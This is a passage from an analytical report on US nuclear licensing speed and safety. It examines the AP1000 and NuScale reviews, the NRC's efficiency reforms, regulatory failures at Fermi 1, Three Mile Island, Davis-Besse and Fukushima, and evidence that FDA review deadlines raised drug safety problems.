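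These figures count only deaths from radiation. If a core damage accident also cost $10 billion in clean-up and the loss of the plant, the expected benefit would rise to about $1.6 million per reactor, and two reactors would nearly cover the cost. This favours careful review of a standard design, because one review benefits every reactor built to it.

Delay can reverse the result. If the extra work held up a utility in the middle of construction by one month, the $50 million in interest would far outweigh everything else in the calculation. The work would prevent about 0.035 radiation deaths per reactor on average, whereas a month of coal power in place of an AP1000 would cause between about 1 and 15 deaths, on the 1980 estimate. This health comparison strongly favors the proponents' case if the review is what delays the reactor and coal replaces its power. But neither the interest nor the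 coal deaths count against the extra work if specialists can do it alongside other work without moving the decision date. The example therefore supports shortening waits more than cutting review hours.

The most important number in the table is the severity of the undiscovered flaw, which nobody knows beforehand. Past reviews give some idea of it.

### The AP1000's shield building

The AP1000's shield building is a thick cylinder around the steel vessel that contains the reactor. It has to withstand earthquakes and tornado debris, guide the air that cools the vessel after an accident, and carry a heavy tank of emergency cooling water on its roof. The original certified design used ordinary reinforced concrete. After the NRC asked vendors to design for aircraft impacts, Westinghouse changed to concrete between two steel plates, with steel bars tying the plates together.

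NRC staff began questioning the new wall in October 2008. A year later, the NRC (2009) wrote to Westinghouse that the design needed changes before the agency could find that it met the regulations. Westinghouse had not shown that the steel and concrete would act as one unit, or that the joints with the ordinary concrete sections would hold. The company also needed a test or a validated analysis to support the design of the ring girder that anchors the roof.

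Westinghouse then added tie bars, thickened the steel plates, strengthened the joints and the ring, and redesigned the roof. Managers and reviewers agreed that the changes had improved the building but disagreed about whether they were enough.

The tie bars were close together in the most heavily loaded 40% of the wall and about three times as far apart in the rest. In one test, a sample with widely spaced bars broke suddenly. John Ma, a senior structural engineer on the NRC staff, refused to endorse the safety evaluation. He argued in *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (Ma, 2010) that a brittle wall could not absorb the energy of an earthquake or an impact, and that the design departed from the standard American concrete code. Two of the NRC's outside consultants had also recommended a redesign.

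Ma's managers replied that the code was not a legal requirement. They relied on Westinghouse's calculations that the design earthquake would not permanently deform the wall and that, at about three times that load, the damage would start in the closely tied sections, which can bend without breaking. Ma doubted that general-purpose software could model such a complicated structure. The managers approved the design over his objection, and the NRC certified it in December 2011.

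The 2009 finding is good evidence that the review had value, because it led to substantial changes that both sides of the later dispute accepted. It is harder to say how much danger those changes removed. The NRC had found that Westinghouse hadn't proved the building strong enough, but it may have been strong enough anyway. The review did test Westinghouse's own choice of the new wall, although a sceptic could say the trouble began with the NRC's request for aircraft protection.

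### NuScale's boron problem

The water in a NuScale reactor contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction shut down. When the emergency cooling valves open, water boils in the core and leaves its boron behind. The steam condenses into nearly pure water, which collects in the downcomer, the outer channel that leads back to the core. If something pushed this water into the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

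NuScale at first said that no credible mechanism could do this, and NRC staff challenged the claim in a request for additional information. The problem became urgent in early 2020, about three years into the review, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took it up. On 27 February, after the committee's meetings, NuScale wrote an internal report acknowledging errors in its analysis. It later added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that boron could mix into the downcomer, and changed the settings that trigger emergency cooling.

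The ACRS wasn't satisfied. José March-Leuba, one of its members, said that a proposed modification depended on ten valves and had "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. In June the committee said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the issue was resolved. The new holes helped only until the emergency valves opened. The water level would then drop below the holes, and the downcomer could lose most of its boron within a few hours.

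Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, thought operators might then trigger the accident themselves by pumping in more water. In his July report, the NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, he called for further design changes to avoid "catastrophic core damage". Lu put the core damage frequency between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3 million a year.

In the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, Lu's supervisor agreed that the downcomer would lose its boron but disagreed that this made the design unacceptable. Operators would have to take several deliberate steps, contrary to their procedures, to inject the water. NRC researchers had found by hand calculation that one way of injecting it might cause a sudden power surge, but only in highly unlikely circumstances.

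On 29 July 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recommended approving NuScale's reactor design, finding reasonable assurance that it could operate safely. But the committee wanted a future licence applicant to work out how operators should recover from boron dilution and to include such accidents in the risk assessment. NRC staff thought including them was unnecessary. In October the ACRS recorded its disagreement and deferred the matter until a company applied to use the design. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) gives recommendations for evaluating the added risk.

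Lu's estimate gives some support to both sides. Even at the top of his range, 1 in 30,000, a module would meet the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. But that risk is worse than the industry's own target for new reactors, and it would undermine the claim that this design was far safer than its predecessors. In the worked example, if a fix removed all of Lu's estimated risk from each of 12 modules, and the smaller core cut the dose from a release to a twentieth, the fix would be worth between $43,000 and $4.3 million per plant. That range is too wide to show whether the review of this problem was too long or too short.

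### NuScale's steam generators

In most pressurised-water reactors, the steam generators stand outside the reactor vessel and water boils around their tubes. NuScale puts the steam generators inside the vessel, and the water boils inside coiled tubes. Boiling inside a tube can make the flow surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. The surges could wear out the tubes, which separate the radioactive cooling water from the steam that drives the turbine.

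The ACRS warned in March 2020 that NuScale had not sufficiently validated the design and performance of the steam generators. NRC staff responded by excluding the integrity of the steam-generator tubes from the matters that the certification settled permanently, along with part of the radiation shielding and possible leaks from a gas-monitoring system. A company wanting to build the reactor would have to resolve all three. Some ACRS members thought that NuScale should have finished the steam-generator work first, and one, Vesna Dimitrijevic, dissented from certifying the design without it.

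Makhijani and Ramana (2023), in *Questions for NuScale VOYGR Reactor Certification*, followed the issue into NuScale's next application, for a 77-megawatt version. They are critics of the project, but their evidence comes from NRC letters. In March 2023 the agency told NuScale that it still lacked test results and analyses on the oscillations. The NRC approved the larger version in May 2025. Critics see the earlier deferral as avoidance, while the Breakthrough Institute objects that it passed the burden to NuScale's customers. In terms of safety assurance, the deferral was a reasonable way to meet a schedule, because the staff said openly what they did not know and no one could build the reactor without answering the question. Deferral would give much less protection if a later reviewer, also short of time, treated the question as closed.

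### What a quiet review proves

Reviewers found problems with the AP1000 and NuScale designs. When reviewers find little, proponents of faster licensing can reasonably suspect that the review was unnecessary, but the company may have been careful because it expected a review.

Suppose a designer who expected no scrutiny would leave ten serious errors in an application. Knowing that reviewers catch nine errors in ten, the designer fixes eight before filing. The reviewers then catch an average of 1.8 of the remaining two. An observer would credit the review with about two corrections, but abolishing it would eventually bring back all ten errors.

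Applicants copy earlier successes, so the questions in one review shape the next application. This is some evidence that applicants anticipate scrutiny, though the result could be better engineering or only better paperwork. NuScale's application is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. The company knew that the NRC would examine its emergency valves closely, yet it filed before finishing the tests. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues during that review, some due to incomplete design work. A company may even file early because it expects the reviewers to find its mistakes.

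Review plausibly deters careless applications, but nobody has shown how large this effect is. Deterrence can't justify every hour of review, because the same argument could be used to defend any procedure, however useless, but it does matter for judging speed mandates. Companies take years to prepare an application, so the first applications to get a fast review were largely prepared by people who expected a slow one. If faster reviews make applicants less careful, the effect will appear only in later applications.

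### Which parts of a review found problems

The clearest benefits came when specialists examined new features and asked for physical evidence. The 2009 objections to the shield building led to tests and a stronger structure. The ACRS's questions about boron led NuScale to change its reactor. For that review, the committee had partly set aside its usual chapter-by-chapter approach to concentrate on a few issues that affected the whole design, and its members considered this more thorough and more efficient.

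There is much less evidence that safety benefited from reopening settled matters, requiring exemptions from rules that plainly don't fit, or requiring licence amendments like the one at Vogtle over nitrogen and compressed air. None of the problems with the shield building, the boron or the steam generators came to light in a mandatory hearing or an environmental review, although environmental reviews mainly look for other kinds of harm. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which favours narrow changes to licensing over sweeping ones, proposes abolishing mandatory hearings and simplifying the environmental work. The record of these two designs gives no strong safety reason to oppose either change.

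The AP1000 and NuScale reviews do give a reason to worry about a fixed deadline for a new design. The NRC docketed the AP1000 amendment in January 2008, so an 18-month deadline would have fallen in July 2009, before Westinghouse submitted its main report on the shield building. NuScale acknowledged its boron error about 36 months after its review began. A deadline might have encouraged better preparation, which might have exposed both problems sooner. But a reviewer who had to decide on the evidence available at 18 months would have had an unproven wall for the AP1000 and a mistaken analysis for NuScale.

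## What efficiency efforts achieved before the deadlines

The NRC was already getting faster before the President ordered it to. Reviews under the speed mandates should therefore be compared with the reviews the agency would probably have done anyway, not with the nine-year ESBWR review. Nobody can know exactly how reviews would have gone without the mandates, but the agency had been trying to become more efficient since the 1990s, and some of the results are on record.

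### The budget threat of 1998

In the 1990s most complaints about the NRC concerned plants already running. Its staff graded each plant under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. In a 1994 study paid for by several utilities, the consulting firm Towers Perrin criticised these assessments as "subjective", according to *Near Death*, a set of slides by the NRC's historian, Wellock. The firm also found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for not complying. The NRC's own inspector general partly agreed, finding a year later that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on the more important safety issues, as Longstreth and colleagues recount.

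Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. Congress's auditors faulted it in 1997 for tolerating declining performance at some plants. The agency correctly told the Senate in 1998 that its critics were making opposing demands.

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by a third unless the agency based its regulation on risk and performance. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, replied that it was already developing such an approach. Jackson (1998), in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, warned that the proposal before the Senate would remove more than 700 of 2,934 staff, including nearly 40% of the people responsible for reactor safety. She argued that the cut would also leave too few people to carry out the reforms the senators wanted.

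Congress settled on something much milder, with both chambers passing bills that gave the NRC about 4% less than the $488.6 million it had requested. In a letter to Domenici, the NRC said it would still have to cut about 170 posts and was reducing reactor inspections and some safety research. A House report also said licence renewals should take no more than two years. The NRC was then planning on about three, including time for a public hearing.

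The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999) records the hearing that followed on 30 July. Senator James Inhofe complained that the NRC had taken four and a half years to approve the transfer of Vogtle's licence between two subsidiaries of one company. Senator Joseph Lieberman said people in his state, where all four reactors had recently been out of service, had feared too little regulation.

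Six months later, the NRC was eliminating 88 managerial posts and expected to finish the first licence renewal, for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, in 25 months, according to its *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999). The plan had allowed three years, and much of the difference may be because the NRC had denied a request for a hearing.

Critics of the industry see the episode as a surrender. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, Jackson eased up on the industry promptly after Domenici's threat. The NRC conceded that the July hearing had been important in accelerating changes already under way, so the agency did not reform unprompted in 1998. But Domenici demanded a different method of regulation without limiting how long any particular safety decision could take, which left the staff free to work out the method.

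### The Reactor Oversight Process and plant performance

The main result was the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced the old grades in 2000. Under it, the NRC ranks each problem at a plant by its importance to safety and responds more strongly to more serious problems. The agency spent two years developing the process and tested it at eight reactors. The industry had made its own proposal in July 1998. Utilities liked the new system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

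American plants were running much better by then. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. The average was just over 60% in the 1980s and began to pass 90% around 2000, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

Most of the rise in capacity factors came before the new inspection process started, so the process can't explain most of it. The NRC's official history credits changes that the industry made after Three Mile Island in operator training, plant management, control rooms and equipment. Capacity factors also measure output rather than safety. A plant can run steadily with a dangerous fault, as Davis-Besse in Ohio did until 2002, when an inspection found that corrosion had eaten a large cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. The record supports only the conclusion that more selective inspection didn't stop the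 fleet from running well.

The Reactor Oversight Process also provides little direct evidence about licensing, since it covers reactors that already have a licence. But its central idea, spending effort in proportion to risk, slowly carried over to licence reviews.

### From Project Aim to published schedules

During the 2000s the NRC prepared for a wave of new reactors, and its staff grew from 3,100 to more than 4,000. Cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident then ended most of the projects. In 2014 the agency began Project Aim to become smaller and more adaptable. The commissioners approved most of its recommendations, and the National Academy of Public Administration endorsed the effort. It is hard to credit Project Aim with speeding up any particular review, because its main purpose was to fit the agency to a shrinking workload.

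The 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the NRC to publish milestone schedules and report on delays, but let the agency choose the dates. Publishing the schedules lets outsiders see when a review is late, and NRC staff can still allow more time for harder applications.

The NRC's first targets were modest. *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021) gives the target for a new reactor's safety review as 36 to 42 months. Even with a good application, the agency expected a combined licence to take three to four years, and both stages of the two-step route to take six to seven. Gilbert and colleagues, who work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants more reactors built, argued that the NRC could cut its safety reviews to 18–24 months without making reactors less safe,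 as it had already proposed to do for plants that make medical isotopes. They thought better-run reviews would produce most of the gain, and new rules much less.

The NRC reached a similar conclusion in its 2022 study of its first NuScale review. It found that staff had not routinely set or managed resource estimates for reviews since the 1990s. It also identified 12 practices worth repeating. For example, the staff and NuScale kept a shared list of the hardest issues from early on. Reviewers needed a safety or regulatory basis for each formal question, and managers read draft evaluations sooner so that they wouldn't demand large changes at the end. The agency also tried to keep the same reviewers throughout.

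Practices like these mostly reduce waiting and rework, so they seem unlikely to weaken safety assurance. The exception is the stricter control of questions, which could screen out a good question along with the needless ones.

In July 2024 the commissioners also changed the mandatory hearing, replacing oral presentations with written material. Longstreth and colleagues say this should halve the time a hearing takes. The hearing comes after the staff's safety review, so the review times below don't reflect the saving.

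Congress's less strict system had little time to work. The NRC reviews its schedules and metrics every three years and finished the first review on 25 April 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025). It changed the schedules again four weeks later to match the President's order.

### The Hermes reviews and the second NuScale review

Several reviews that the NRC finished between 2023 and May 2025 give a better idea of how fast it worked before the deadlines. Kairos Power, which is developing reactors cooled by molten salt, applied for construction permits for its Hermes 1 and Hermes 2 test reactors in Tennessee. Abilene Christian University in Texas applied to build a small research reactor. NuScale's second application was for the 77-megawatt version of its design. The figures come from the NRC and cover only the safety review.

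| Review | Planned | Actual | Resources used, compared with the NRC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 6% less |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 months | 10 months | 43% less |
| Abilene Christian construction permit | 22 months | 21 months | 13% less |
| NuScale second design approval | 24 months | 22 months | 8% less |

The baseline in every row is the NRC's own plan. An agency that wants to finish early has some reason to plan for more time than it needs, so the actual times are more informative than the margins.

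NuScale's second review took 22 months, compared with 42 months for its first, excluding rulemaking in both cases, but the reviewers already knew the basic design. The drop from the AP600's review to the AP1000's first one was even larger. Much of NuScale's gain may therefore be time the NRC always saves when it reviews a reactor similar to one it has already reviewed.

The same goes for Hermes 2, where the NRC could reuse environmental information from Hermes 1. Hermes 1 is better evidence because it had no such predecessor and its review still took only 18 months. But it was a much easier case than a commercial power station, since a test reactor is small.

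Few other reviews are available as evidence. In five of the eight quarters from April 2024 to March 2026, the NRC completed no new-reactor licensing action of the kinds the 2019 Act covers.

Even so, the record allows a rough estimate of how much extra speed the mandates required. Before the order, the NRC had planned 27 months for the safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor. The four reviews in the table finished 5% to 29% early. If Kemmerer's had done the same, it would have taken 19 to 26 months. An 18-month limit on a construction permit review is therefore one to eight months shorter than the time the agency might have achieved anyway.

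The gap is probably much wider for a combined licence. The NRC had not completed a combined licence review for several years, and in 2021 it estimated that one would take three to four years. A combined licence also requires a finished design, which the Hermes permits did not require. Hermes 1 is therefore weak evidence that 18 months is enough for "a new reactor of any type".

### Faster power uprates

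Power uprates are a better place to look for improvement because the same kinds of request recur. In May 2024, two months before the ADVANCE Act became law, the agency told the Nuclear Energy Institute in a letter that it would aim to review the largest uprates in 12 months, medium ones in nine and the smallest in six, according to the NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness*. The Institute, which had been pressing for changes, gives the previous targets as 18, 12 and nine months, which makes the new ones a quarter to a third shorter.

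To meet them, reviewers consider how much the extra power affects each part of the plant's safety case. They then give that part a minimal, limited or comprehensive review, according to NRC slides. Companies can combine related requests in one application to avoid repeating the same analysis. The details were worked out in seven public workshops between 2024 and spring 2026.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* reports that the NRC staff also expected the ACRS would not need to review most uprates. Unlike the other changes, this one removes a check by people outside the staff. That may be reasonable when the NRC has already reviewed many similar requests, and the staff still expected the committee to review unusual ones.

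Longstreth and colleagues report early results from a session at the NRC's 2026 conference. Review schedules were 40% shorter, review duration was 47% shorter, and the work took 45% less effort. About 90% of reviews finished earlier than expected. They don't give the baseline or the number of reviews. They also don't define "schedule" and "duration", which may mean the planned time and the actual time.

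By Csontos's figures, the staff hours for medium and large uprates had already roughly tripled. If the 45% saving is measured from that level, reviewers still spend about 65% more hours than they did on the early uprates, and the programme has reversed about two-thirds of the growth. The saving would then be less alarming than "45% less effort" sounds. If the baseline is instead an NRC estimate, part of the saving could exist only because the estimate was too high.

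The timing also makes the improvement hard to attribute. The targets came a year before the President's order, but the results run to spring 2026, so some of the reviews took place under the order. Nobody has published separate figures for the reviews completed before May 2025. The 2024 changes probably produced much of the improvement, since the sorting of topics and the combined applications were already under way, but the data can't show how much.

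Most of the hard cases were also still to come. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 30 applications for 2026 to 2030, counted by reactor, including 18 for the largest kind of uprate. Thomas Kindred, an engineer at Southern Company, expected his company's uprates to move about 36 months faster than earlier ones. The saving forecast by this applicant is twice the old 18-month target for the largest kind of uprate, so he was presumably adding up several reviews or including the company's own preparation.

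### The rule that took six years

Efficiency reforms could also take years. The 2019 Act required the NRC to write new licensing rules, Part 53, that would suit any reactor technology. The agency set out its plan in April 2020. After more than 30 public meetings, companies and other participants worried that the draft would not speed anything up, so the staff revised it. They took comments until February 2025 and published the final rule on 30 March 2026.

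Commissioner Wright (2026) told senators that the NRC had finished the rule "nine months ahead of schedule", though it still took almost six years from the plan. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had warned in 2018 that such a rule would take several years and probably wouldn't make licensing faster. Early readers of the final version do see real improvements for some advanced reactors. But Gilbert and colleagues noted in 2021 that most of the first companies were planning to apply under the old rules, so the new rule came too late for them.

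Longstreth and colleagues go further, arguing that reform can itself slow an agency down because reviewers and companies may need years to learn a new system. Their best example is the combined licence. Its designers wanted to spare companies the risk of building a reactor they couldn't get permission to run, but at Vogtle it led to the long series of amendments. The ESBWR review, which was under way when the NRC rewrote its licensing regulation, also supports the argument.

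Small changes to the way reviewers work appear to bring results sooner than new rules do. The changes to uprate reviews seem to have brought results within two years, and written hearings needed little learning. Longstreth and colleagues count more than 25 NRC rulemakings in progress as a result of the 2025 order, so the agency's staff and applicants have a great deal to learn while the 18-month deadlines are in force.

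## How schedule pressure has distorted safety decisions

Reviewers who have to learn new rules while meeting a deadline may accept weaker evidence than they otherwise would. Critics have accused nuclear regulators of this several times, not always fairly. In most of those cases, the pressure came from a company's costs or a government's ambitions, not from a published deadline. The best evidence on published deadlines comes from drug approval.

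### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, whose president also ran Detroit's electric utility, applied to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes plutonium fuel while it runs, and liquid sodium would cool it. Sodium can burn in air and explode on contact with water.

The ACRS had reviewed the preliminary plans in June 1955. According to *The Power Reactor Development Company Controversy*, a chapter of the regulatory history *Controlling the Atom*, the committee objected that the company's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally". It wanted to know, for example, what would happen if operators loaded too much fuel, and whether the reactor would stay stable as plutonium built up. Experiments on a much smaller breeder in Idaho had suggested that the chain reaction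 could speed up as the core got hotter, which makes a reactor hard to control. In November 1955 one of these experiments partly melted that reactor's core in about two seconds. A larger test reactor might have answered many of the committee's questions, but the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, did not expect it to run until 1959.

As a promoter of nuclear power, the AEC also had political reasons not to wait. Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build power reactors itself in a crash programme, while the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that private companies were already making good progress. The House rejected the Democrats' bill by 203 votes to 191 on 24 July 1956. Eleven days later, the AEC gave Fermi 1 its construction permit without a public hearing.

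By then the ACRS had reviewed the project again and found "insufficient information" to conclude that the reactor could operate safely, as Longstreth and colleagues recount. Strauss had also told Congress that he had promised to attend the groundbreaking. None of this proves that politics decided the vote, but his promise would have made it awkward for him, as chairman, to refuse the permit.

Three labour unions challenged the permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), even though the majority described the ACRS report as "at best noncommittal". The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor, because the company was building at its own risk and the AEC could not take the money spent into account. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, doubted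 that regulators would ignore that money. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used. His objection applies equally to a modern construction permit that leaves safety questions open.

The later record is more favorable to the AEC than the usual story of an ignored warning. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards withdrew its earlier reservations, explaining that fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union, and more work on the small Idaho reactor, had since supplied the missing data. It recommended letting Fermi 1 run at up to 1 megawatt of heat, compared with the 200 megawatts planned for full power.

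The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) dates the partial fuel melt to 5 October 1966. A problem with the flow of sodium melted 2 of the 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped. The cause differed from the instability that had worried the committee in 1955, so the accident doesn't show that its early doubts were right or that a later permit would have prevented the melting. The 1956 decision was still a poor one on the evidence available. The AEC was betting that research would answer the open questions before the reactor started, and some of the answers came from foreign reactors it did not control.

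### Three Mile Island

Pressure to issue licences can also affect safety at plants that already have them, because the same agency reviews applications and oversees operating plants. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactors' manufacturer recognised the danger, but nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

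President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of both supporters and opponents of nuclear power, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its 1979 report criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. The NRC was four years old and had no duty to promote the industry, but the commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" (quoted in Longstreth et al.).

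The NRC's response suggests what it had neglected. It created an office to collect and study operating data from all plants, stationed two inspectors at each one and tightened the requirements for operators. But plant operators complained in a 1981 survey that the stream of new orders and reports was distracting them from running their plants safely.

The Kemeny criticism is about where an agency puts its people and attention. It doesn't show that a hurried licence review caused the accident. A speed mandate could do similar damage without weakening any licence review, if managers met the deadlines by moving engineers to licence reviews from the study of faults at running plants.

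### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor for an inspection, then let it keep running. The control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in the lid of the steel vessel, and operators of similar plants had found cracks in theirs. A nozzle with a crack running around it might break off and let cooling water escape. On 3 August the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

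FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order that would close the plant by 31 December 2001, and the agency's lawyers and its most senior manager approved it. The commissioners received it for information on 21 November. Eight days later, the director of the reactor office concluded that the plant could run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, such as adding an operator in the control room.

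The inspection found cracked nozzles, as expected, and also the hole in the lid, which surprised the NRC. According to Nuclear Engineering International, acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165 millimetres thick, leaving only a stainless steel lining of about 6 millimetres at that spot.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported on the decision on 30 December 2002. The commissioners replied within ten days, and the NRC published their rebuttal with the inspector general's five findings:

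| Inspector general's finding | Commissioners' reply |
|---|---|
| A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown was a large part of the reason for the delay. | Safety came first. The expert staff agreed unanimously that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. |
| The 31 December date had no scientific basis, so staff could not explain why it was safer than 1 January. | The NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date. |
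| The agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. | The staff applied the normal standard of reasonable assurance. |
| The director said he never meant to issue the order, because he lacked a legal basis for it. | No senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. |
| Staff did not fully understand the extra precautions or write down their analysis. | Partly true, and the agency would correct it. |

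The commissioners had the stronger case on several points. Staff had correctly predicted the size and type of the nozzle cracks, and nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when the agency made its decision. The delay probably enlarged the hole very little, since it lasted 47 days and rust and acid deposits had been visible on the lid in 2000. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, says the inspection vindicated staff whom the agency had overruled. That is hard to reconcile with the unanimous agreement recorded in the inspector general's own report.

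But unanimity reached so soon after a shutdown order was finished is hard to interpret. The experts may have learned something that changed their minds, or they may have stopped arguing once the director's preference was clear. A written analysis from November 2001 would help an outsider tell which, but the staff did not publish theirs until 3 December 2002, more than a year after the decision and well after the discovery of the hole.

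The finding about the burden of proof matters most for licensing. If the evidence leaves a 1 in 10 chance that a nozzle is dangerously cracked, reviewers can't prove that the plant is unsafe, but they don't have reasonable assurance that it is safe either. The decision then depends on whether the agency requires reviewers to prove danger or the company to prove safety. The argument over 31 December and 1 January also put the burden on reviewers. One more day never makes a measurable difference to the risk, so reviewers will lose if they have to show why a plant can run on one day but not the next.

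The inspector general also observed that the decision, made three years after the 1998 budget threat, was consistent with one of the NRC's performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. That goal is reasonable in general, but here it gave managers a respectable reason to prefer the later date.

The staff's risk estimate covered only the hazard they already knew about, a broken nozzle. An inspection can also find hazards that nobody has thought of, and a calculation showing that the inspection can safely be postponed leaves out that benefit. Reviewers also lose a chance to find such hazards when they drop a question from a licence review because the known risk looks small.

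### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the electricity supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres.

In 2008 the company's engineers calculated, from a government earthquake forecast, that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres. Managers doubted the method and asked a civil engineering society to study it further. They did not build a higher wall or move the emergency generators while they waited. The regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but it did not force the company to act. The regulator was also part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

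An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It described a case of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. It found that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had resisted new requirements because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and that the regulators had gone along with this.

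The company had a partial defence, since the forecast was disputed and a large wall would have been expensive. But the dispute was a reason to study the risk quickly and take cheap precautions in the meantime. The study had no deadline to force a decision. A speed mandate requiring the regulator to settle known hazards within a year might have made this plant safer.

### Deadlines in drug approval

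The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. Congress then let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to review nine in ten applications on time. The deadline was 12 months for an ordinary drug, cut to 10 in 1997, and six months for a priority drug, such as one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The FDA's position resembles the NRC's present one more closely than any of the nuclear cases does.

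In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadline had more safety problems than drugs it had approved at other times. The drugs approved close to the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

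The FDA objected that Carpenter's data contained errors. Its head of drugs, Janet Woodcock, also said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Carpenter accepted that there were mistakes, corrected them and added newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, in the updated data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved on deadline later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious, or left the market. The figure for the other 226 drugs was 5%.

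The dispute over data errors matters because those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first tested whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit for priority drugs, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When the limit for ordinary drugs fell from 12 months to 10, the peak moved from the twelfth month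 to the tenth, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

They then followed 337 drugs from the deadline years and compared those approved in the two months before the deadline with the rest. An odds ratio above 1 means the event was more common among the deadline drugs. For rare events, an odds ratio of 3 means the event was roughly three times as likely. The ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

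| Later event | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker discontinues a form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges for warnings and withdrawals exclude 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but they are too wide to show how large the effect is. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. These checks make the alternative less likely, but they can't rule out an unmeasured difference.

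The study also suggests how a deadline might do harm. FDA staff told a government inspector general in 2003 that they had to rush the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the warnings on the label. After the deadlines took effect, fewer drugs went to an advisory committee before approval. The study found weaker evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved just before the deadline. If something similar happened at the NRC, the late stages of a review would suffer most, including the ACRS's questions and the final editing of the safety evaluation report.

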